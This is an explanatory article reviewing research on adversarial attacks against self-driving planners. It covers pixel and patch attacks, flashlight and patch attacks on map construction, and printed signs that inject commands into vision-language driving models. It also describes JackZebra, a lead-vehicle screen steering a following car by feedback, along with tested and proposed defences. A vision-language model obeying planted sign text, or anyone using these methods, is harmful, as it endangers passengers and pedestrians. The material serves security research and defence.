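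*Off the Rails* gives no results for random pixel changes of the same size, but it tests other computed attacks under the same limit. One distorted the image features as much as possible without regard to the path, and DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1.0%, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

The patches were compared with random patterns. The clean collision rates differ from those above because all of these scenes had a suitable vehicle close ahead.

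| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The computed patch was much weaker than the pixel changes and had almost no effect on GTRS-DP. Its reported success rates of 51% to 69% make it look stronger than it was, because they count any fall in the driving score as a success. Random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time by the same measure.

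Because NAVSIM follows only one planned path per scene, the tests do not show whether the car would recover when it planned again. Computing a new pixel change takes one or two seconds, which is too slow for a live camera feed, so the researchers also tried applying one fixed change to every image. On a smaller set of drives, DiffusionDrive collided in 34.7% of scenes with the fixed change and 44.3% with tailored changes. For GTRS-Dense, the fixed change raised the collision rate only from 11.1% to 15.2%.

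Simple image processing offered little protection. Smoothing the images cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack from 44.3% to 27.2%, but smoothing, random noise and colour changes did not help the GTRS planners much. *Off the Rails* recommends a separate geometric check on the chosen path, similar to the validation layer that Waymo describes, but does not test one. Either check could miss a bad path if it relied on the same false data as the planner.

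### A road edge in the wrong place

Some planners depend on a map that the car builds as it drives. In online map construction, a model turns images from cameras around the car into lines for the road edges, lane dividers and crossings. The planner then plans a path between those lines.

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that two map construction models, VectorMapNet and MapTR, tend to draw both sides of a road alike. They selected 100 symmetric scenes from nuScenes, such as straight roads, and 100 asymmetric ones, such as forks where one edge turns away and the other runs straight on. VectorMapNet drew 60 of the asymmetric scenes as symmetric, but only 7 of the symmetric scenes as asymmetric. MapTR showed a much weaker tendency, with 31 and 19 such errors respectively.

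One likely cause is that only about a quarter of the scenes in the training data are asymmetric. Another is that the model uses each road edge to help predict the other. If something hides the start of a turn, the model relies on the opposite edge and predicts a straight road.

An attacker can use a flashlight or a roadside adversarial patch to hide the road edge from the model that maps the road from a car's camera images. Placing the flashlight only requires querying the model, but computing the patch requires full access to it. The attacker can aim either to remove a turn from the map or to make the road edge turn too early, so that the car might cut the corner and hit the real edge. Lou and colleagues simulated both attacks in 100 asymmetric scenes, where the two sides of the road differ in shape, using MapTR as the map model and a standard path planner.

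| Result | No attack | Flashlight, random search | Flashlight, full method | Patch, random search | Patch, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an unreachable goal | 27% | 34% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Scenes with a path across the real road edge | 10% | 22% | 27% | 11% | 21% |

A goal counts as unreachable if the planner finds no path to it on the car's own map. Without an attack, this happened in 27% of the scenes. The attack raised that rate by 17 percentage points, while a random search for a good position raised it by 6 or 7. The scenes had asymmetric roads, which were the hardest kind for the model and made up about a fifth of the validation data.

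Newer map models had lower starting rates but did not stop the attack. The rate rose from 17% to as much as 30% for MapQR and from 19% to as much as 39% for GeMap. For a version of GeMap that also used lidar, it rose from 15% to 27%, even though neither the light nor the patch affected the lidar data. A car with a stored map could detect that a turn had disappeared, but the researchers did not test this.

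The attack also disrupted VAD, an end-to-end planner that builds a map internally. The average distance between its planned path and the recorded one grew from 0.77 to about 3.7 metres. The distance under attack was almost the same for every aim and method, which suggests that the attack disrupts planning generally rather than giving the attacker precise control over where the car goes.

As a defence, the researchers trained MapTR for longer on 2,471 asymmetric scenes. Unlike adversarial training, this uses no attacked images. It reduced the rate of unreachable goals from 44% to 33% under the flashlight attack, but only to 41% under the patch attack. It had little effect on early turns, where the rate of unsafe paths fell from 26% to 21% under the flashlight attack and rose from 17% to 18% under the patch attack.

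### Written signs taken as commands

A planner built on a vision-language model can read. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), systems such as Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD can make human-like driving decisions and explain them in words. Reading helps a planner understand a handwritten detour sign or a road worker's board, but it also lets anyone with a printer put instructions in front of the planner.

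In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on DriveLM, a system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about images from six cameras and then prompts it for an action. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5. Newer models have since overtaken both. The attack is black-box, but the researchers assume that the attacker knows the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

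A sign's wording and appearance both affect whether the attack works. In one scene with pedestrians on a crosswalk, a sign telling the car to proceed failed in one pair of colours and worked in another. The method therefore first uses another language model to propose short phrases and learn from the target's answers which ones work. It then searches combinations of phrase and colours and keeps those that succeed across many images, because the attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will see.

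The researchers tested the finished signs on street images that the search had not used. They also tested printed signs with a small robot car that had another vehicle stopped in front of it. The table shows how often the model gave the command the attacker wanted.

| Test | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New street images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
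| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The result is clear for GPT-4o but less so for InternVL, which often chose the attacker's command even without a sign. On the street images, the sign raised InternVL's rate by only 18 percentage points, and the rates with and without the sign both varied widely between runs. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads better. If so, better reading could make this attack easier unless developers also improve how models decide which text to obey.

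In one test, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that the robot could collide with something but cited the sign on the vehicle ahead as evidence that moving forward was safe. A model's explanation does not always reflect how it reached its answer, but this one at least shows that the sign had not kept the model from detecting the obstacle. In another example, the model chose to turn left, as an attacker's sign instructed, despite a genuine stop sign in the same scene. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may not understand the instruction.

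The researchers tested the effects of wording and colour separately in cases where the attacker wanted the car to proceed. With GPT-4o, signs with optimised phrases in plain colours succeeded 66% of the time, and signs with a random phrase in optimised colours succeeded 58% of the time. Optimising both raised the success rate to 84%.

Adversarial patches were less effective than written signs at misleading vision-language models in a simulated drone landing. A patch that covered 5.5% of the image misled LLaVA 10% of the time, and one that covered 64% misled it 40% of the time. Written signs misled GPT-4o in 73% of cases. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but an attacker could not easily cover two thirds of a car's view with a patch.

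### Telling useful signs from false ones

The simplest defence would be to make the planner ignore all text, but it would then also ignore a sign warning of a closed road. Accepting only authenticated signs has a similar problem on a public street, where a flagger may have only a handheld board. Burbano and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three other defences: filters that look for commands in the image or in the model's output, training that discourages the model from obeying such text, and methods with a mathematical guarantee against patches.

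In a follow-up study, *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out that the words "turn right" can direct a car round a roadblock or over a cliff, so a model can fail either by ignoring the words or by always obeying them. They therefore measure how often models follow both useful and misleading text. Their main tests concern image editing and household robots, so the exact rates may not apply to driving.

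Most of the seven models could read the text but usually did not use it in their plans. GPT-5 followed useful text 3.7% of the time and never followed misleading text. The signs in *CHAI* were more successful, but the tasks differed. In DriveLM, the model had to say what to do and had no competing instruction, whereas Chang and colleagues gave each model an explicit instruction that conflicted with the text. In their basic test, they also used small white lettering in a corner of the image and did not search for effective wording or colours. A planner with a firm route instruction may therefore resist false signs better, but it also risks ignoring real ones.

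Their defence uses three models. One lists any instructions visible in the scene, another decides whether to follow them or the user, and the third makes the plan. The table gives the rates for five of the models.

| Model | Misleading text followed, before | Misleading text followed, after | Useful text followed, before | Useful text followed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
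| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

Both new steps were necessary. When the researchers added only the step that lists instructions, Gemini followed misleading text 36% of the time, more often than with no defence, presumably because listing the text drew Gemini's attention to it without making Gemini evaluate it.

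These results are strong, but the judge can only check whether an instruction makes sense. That should be enough to reject a sign that directs the car into a crosswalk full of people. But a false "road closed" sign on an open street is plausible, and a human driver would probably obey it too. Running three models in sequence also takes longer than running one, and the delay matters more in a moving car than in image editing.

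### From edited images to printed objects

Most of these results come from recorded images that researchers altered by computer. A physical object must still work despite the effects of printing, changing light, distance and camera distortion, and the evidence that it can is stronger for some attacks than for others.

DERAIL did not test its attacks physically. It trained its patches to tolerate some rotation, shifting and scaling, but applied them only by editing recorded images. The pixel changes have no direct physical equivalent, because nobody in the street can alter every pixel a camera records.

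The map attack worked outdoors. Lou and colleagues drove a test car with six cameras through eight asymmetric scenes and compared the maps MapTR drew with and without an attack. MapTR drew a straight road in one scene with no attack, in all eight with the flashlight, and in seven with a printed patch one metre square. Making it draw the road edge turning early was harder, and worked in three scenes with the flashlight and two with the patch. In a small trial at night, the flashlight could still make MapTR draw a straight road, but the patches were almost invisible.

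In those trials, the car recorded images at chosen places, and the researchers measured errors in the resulting maps without letting a planner steer by them. The effect fades once the car has passed the light or patch, so a planner that redraws its map might recover in time. A display that changes in response to the victim could keep up the deception for longer. In one trial, a passing vehicle briefly hid the start of the turn and the map also wrongly showed a straight road, so ordinary traffic can cause this error too.

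Written signs seem to lose less of their effect than other attacks when they move from digital images to the physical world. With GPT-4o, success rates were slightly higher for printed signs in the robot test than for signs added digitally to street images, although the two tests used different scenes and tasks. A physical attack has to work from different angles and in poor light, and large letters are designed to be readable in those conditions. However, the robot test only counted the commands that the model gave in response to photographs from the robot's camera, and driving in traffic is very different from moving a robot indoors. The study's only closed-loop result comes from a simulated drone, which landed on the more dangerous of two roofs in 92% of runs when that roof carried a sign calling it safe.

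### Models the attacker cannot inspect

A company does not normally publish the network that drives its cars, so an attacker would have to design the deception on another model and hope that it transfers. Attacks that make fine changes to pixels usually don't transfer. *Off the Rails* tested a fixed pixel change computed on DiffusionDrive against the GTRS planners, and the reverse, and found almost no effect. Some of the effect survived between GTRS planners, which share the same image-processing network. A change computed on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's driving score from 0.86 to 0.78.

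Chang and colleagues found an even sharper drop in success when they moved an attack from one vision-language model to another. Pixel changes computed on the open model Qwen made Qwen follow the attacker's goal up to 94% of the time, compared with under 3% for random noise. The same changes worked on InternVL at most 14% of the time and on GPT-4o about 1% of the time. The researchers allowed changes twice as large as DERAIL's.

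Attacks that exploit a weakness common to several models should transfer better, and the map attack partly did. Lights positioned for MapTR raised VectorMapNet's rate of unreachable goals from 58% to 66%, and patches raised it to 73%. The attempt to cause early turns did not transfer. VectorMapNet's starting rate was too high for it to be a good stand-in for a commercial system. The model was also not tested with lights and patches in random positions, so some of the increase may come from blocking the view.

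Written signs seem the most likely to transfer between models, because the same words mean the same thing to any model that can read them. But Burbano and colleagues use "transferability" to mean success on new images with the same model. They designed separate signs for GPT-4o and InternVL in the robot tests, and do not report how well a sign made for one works on the other. Both are general-purpose models, and a model trained for driving might give less weight to a stranger's sign. The researchers leave that question to future work.

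## A lead vehicle that steers another car to a different destination

An attacker may want to divert a car to a different destination without crashing or stopping it. *Beyond Crash* presents JackZebra, a system that does this from a vehicle driving just ahead. A screen on the back of the lead vehicle shows a series of adversarial patches, each of which makes the car behind steer slightly left, slightly right or straight ahead. The victim car stays on the road and avoids other traffic, but it follows the attacker's route.

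Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already described a "hijacking" attack in *ControlLoc*, but it misled a car's tracking of nearby objects, and they judged it by collisions and emergency stops. JackZebra succeeds only if the victim arrives at the attacker's destination. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's route or see its planner's output.

### Steering another car by feedback

JackZebra applies feedback control to the position of another car, as cruise control does to a car's own speed. In feedback control, a controller measures a result, compares it with a target and adjusts its next command to reduce the difference.

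The researchers prepare a small set of images in advance, each for one steering direction. During the drive, the lead vehicle uses its rear camera and its own GPS position to estimate where the victim is and which way it is heading. It then calculates the change in steering that would bring the victim onto the attacker's route:

steering correction = −k₁ × (sideways distance from the attacker's route) − k₂ × (heading error)

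The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the system reacts. The minus signs mean that a victim too far to the left gets a push to the right. The screen then shows the image whose effect is closest to this correction.

In one simulated run, the victim's route turned left at an intersection, but the attacker wanted the car to go straight. As the two vehicles approached the intersection, the victim began to drift left. The lead vehicle detected the drift and switched to an image meant to steer the victim right, and the victim drove straight across.

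Feedback keeps small errors from accumulating. Suppose the images are slightly too weak, so the victim drifts 0.2 metres towards its own route every half second. Without feedback, it is 4 metres off the attacker's route after 10 seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. If the attacker instead removes half of the existing error every half second, the error levels off at 0.4 metres, where each correction cancels the new drift. The attacker can therefore succeed with a rough model of the victim if most of the pushes go in the right direction.

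A planner that keeps steering back towards its route will normally cancel small random errors from sensor noise over hundreds of planning cycles. But the lead vehicle observes each attempt to steer back and counters it, like an opponent in a stochastic game.

### Thirty-four diversions out of 39

The researchers took 13 routes from Bench2Drive and gave each three alternatives, with one, two or three intersections. At every intersection, the attacker's route went a different way from the victim's. A run counted as a success if the victim came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination before the time limit expired.

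The tests used two end-to-end planners in the CARLA simulator. SimLingo, developed at Wayve (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is a vision-language model that drives with a camera and no lidar. TCP, from *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2022), is a smaller and older model.

| Intersections | SimLingo diverted | TCP diverted | Average distance SimLingo followed the attacker's route |
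|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 65 m |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 128 m |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 174 m |
| All | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 | 122 m |

These success rates are high, but the distances were short. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car covers 174 metres in 21 seconds, so the destination was only a few corners away. With three intersections, 20 of 26 runs (77%) succeeded. If the chance of success is the same at each intersection and independent of the others, it is about 92% per intersection, and the chance of succeeding at ten in a row would be about 42%. A diversion across a city would be much harder than the ones in the study.

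The researchers attribute most of the failures to crashes of the simulation software, to narrow roads, and to traffic lights and other vehicles that kept the lead vehicle from holding its position. The software crashes are not evidence of how well the attack works, but traffic would also separate the two vehicles in a real city.

On one route, the attack failed in three of the 14 combinations of weather and light that the researchers tried. Hard rain blurred the images at noon and at sunset, and on a cloudy evening a reflection changed the screen's colours. In all three cases the victim covered 55.4% of the attacker's route, so it probably stopped following at the same place each time. These failures are evidence that the images matter, because the victim left the attacker's car even though it was still ahead. A planner trained on human driving might otherwise tend to follow any car ahead,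 whatever images it displayed.

### How normal the driving looked

The researchers argue that a passenger in an unfamiliar city might not notice the diversion, but they did not test this with passengers. Instead, they compared SimLingo's driving under attack with its driving when it was assigned the attacker's route.

The hijacked car ran none of seven red lights, because the lead vehicle stops at signals and turns off the images until the road is clear. It ran two of five stop signs, both times stopping behind the lead vehicle but not again at the line. The researchers point out that human drivers also make rolling stops.

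The car reportedly braked hard 44 times per run under attack and 97 times without one. Those numbers are too high for separate braking events on routes this short, so they are probably counts of simulation steps in which the car was braking hard. The hijacked car also had a vehicle ahead that matched its speed, which would make its driving smoother with or without the images.

### What the feedback contributes

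The study did not test the attack without feedback, so it is unclear how many of the 34 diversions depended on it, but one result suggests that it was important. After the screen changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time for SimLingo and 79% for TCP. Steering that ignored the screen would do so about half the time. A single image therefore controls the steering imprecisely, and something has to correct the errors for the victim to reach a particular place.

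The physical trials did not use feedback either. A small model car, driven by TCP and set to go straight, followed another model car, which displayed the images on a phone in a preset order. The table gives the average steering angle in two indoor settings. Negative angles are to the left.

| Setting | No image | "Left" image | "Straight" image | "Right" image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.4° | −20.5° | −5.3° | +13.1° |
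| Second | +0.3° | Not used | +0.2° | +10.0° |

This shows that images on a real screen can steer a real camera-driven vehicle, but not that they can divert it, because the car had no destination and no intersection to cross. The reported 100% compliance means the car completed the preset sequence.

The "straight" image in the first setting also produced an average steering error of 5.3 degrees to the left. At that steering angle, a full-size car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase would follow a circle with a radius of about 29 metres and begin to leave a 3.5-metre lane after about 7 metres. With errors of this size, a preset sequence could hardly take a car through several intersections, so a full-scale attack would need the feedback that the physical trials lacked.

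### Without access to the model, and with a defence

For the main tests, the researchers computed the images with full access to the victim's model. They call this "grey-box" because the attacker still cannot see the model's live output or planned route.

The researchers also tested the attack on four routes without giving the attacker access to the victim's model. They computed images using one version of TCP and showed them to two others, which had the same type of image-processing network but different later layers. One of these two followed the attacker's route to the end all four times. The other, which had received extra training, completed two routes and covered 89% and 79% of the remaining two.

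This imitates an attacker whose copy of the software is out of date well. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who has never had a copy, because all three versions are closely related. The study did not test images made for SimLingo on TCP or the reverse, and fixed patterns computed on one driving model have usually failed on models with a different design. Feedback can make up for weakened images only if they still have some effect.

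The one defence tested smooths the parts of a camera image where brightness changes abruptly, as it tends to do in adversarial patches. It reduced the attack's successes from 13 in 14 tests to 9 in 14 and added about 11 milliseconds per image. The researchers consider this effect minor because the victim cars escaped only near the end of the longer routes, when a passenger would already be most of the way to the wrong place. The attack did fail five times instead of once, but with so few tests the difference could be chance.

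### Why a car with a route can leave it

Both victims had a route throughout. An end-to-end planner usually receives its route as an input alongside the camera images, and nothing afterwards checks whether the chosen path follows it. SimLingo receives either the next two points on the route or a short command such as "turn left". Under the current CARLA competition rules, those points can be up to 200 metres apart.

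Route points normally have a strong effect on steering. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023), a model trained with points about 30 metres apart never left its route, while the same model trained with commands alone left it 0.86 times per kilometre. When forced out of their lane, models trained with points steered towards the nearest one, which usually brought them back. JackZebra's images had to overcome this tendency if the victims received their route as points.

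The strength of the tendency depends on how a test supplies the route points. In the training data that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined, the next point was typically 5 metres ahead of the car. In Bench2Drive's own tests, it was roughly ten times as far away and moved in jumps of tens of metres. This could make a car easier to divert, although the benchmark's default controller could make it harder because it steers towards the route point. Their experiments covered only UniAD and VAD, so the size of either effect on SimLingo and TCP is unknown.

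Some planners make little use of their route even without an attacker. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Hua, Wang and colleagues gave the Transfuser planner wrong or random driving commands, and its score on the NAVSIM benchmark hardly changed. With no commands, the score rose slightly. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that planners which score a list of candidate paths failed to follow more than 30% of the commands at intersections that differed from the human driver's original command.

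One cause is that most datasets pair each scene with a single command, so a model can learn to guess the turn from the images. The same work introduces a dataset of 14,918 intersection scenes with every feasible command for each, and training on it made several kinds of planner follow commands better. A planner that relies more on its route should also be harder to divert with images, but nobody has tested such a planner against JackZebra.

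### Tests that would miss a diversion

A successful diversion would count as a safe drive if safety were measured only by crashes. NAVSIM's driving score would not reflect much of the diversion either, since a wrong turn is neither a collision nor a departure from the road. A legal turn would also give a validation layer like Waymo's no grounds for rejection.

Other tests measure whether a car follows its route. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a run ends when the car is more than 30 metres from its assigned route. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap* proposes a yes-or-no score for following the command. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) reports the share of instructions that a planner follows, and counts a turn into the wrong branch of an intersection as a failure. Developers could use any of these measures to test a planner under attack.

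### Would a better-equipped car notice?

*Beyond Crash* recommends that future defences compare the camera images with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors. It does not test these checks, so the following account of how each would probably perform is inference.

*A route check.* JackZebra changes what the victim's camera sees but leaves its GPS alone, so the car still has the data to work out that it has left its route. Suppose it raises an alarm at 30 metres, like CARLA. If the route turns left at a right angle and the car goes straight on, the alarm comes 30 metres past the turn, or after 3.6 seconds at 30 kilometres an hour. At a fork where the roads separate by only 10 degrees, the car has to travel

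30 / sin(10°) ≈ 173 metres

before the alarm, which is about the length of the longest diversions in the study.

*Map matching.* A car that matches its position to individual roads on a map could detect sooner that it had taken the wrong branch, once the two roads are further apart than its positioning error. An attacker could try to defeat this by also falsifying the car's position, for example with false GPS signals, but that would require a second attack coordinated with the first.

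Many navigation systems calculate a new route after a missed turn, which could hide a single diversion. Repeated diversions are stronger evidence of an attack. If a car misses one turn in 100 by accident, and the misses are independent, it will miss three in a row about once in a million sequences of three. Roadworks can also cause several detours in a row, so a sensible alarm would check whether the same vehicle was in front each time.

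Adding lidar and radar would not necessarily prevent the diversion, even though images on a screen cannot fool these sensors. They detect where the road is clear, and at most intersections both the right street and the wrong one are clear. Extra sensors help mainly by giving the car a more reliable position on the map.

Remote staff would probably notice a diversion only if the car alerted them, since the longest ones in the study took well under a minute and few people could watch every car in a fleet that closely. An automatic alert from the route check would solve this. Stopping at once could leave the passenger next to the attacker, so it would be better for the car to drop back or turn off as soon as another road is available. JackZebra's design suggests this would work, because it relies on the victim car returning to ordinary driving whenever the screen is off.
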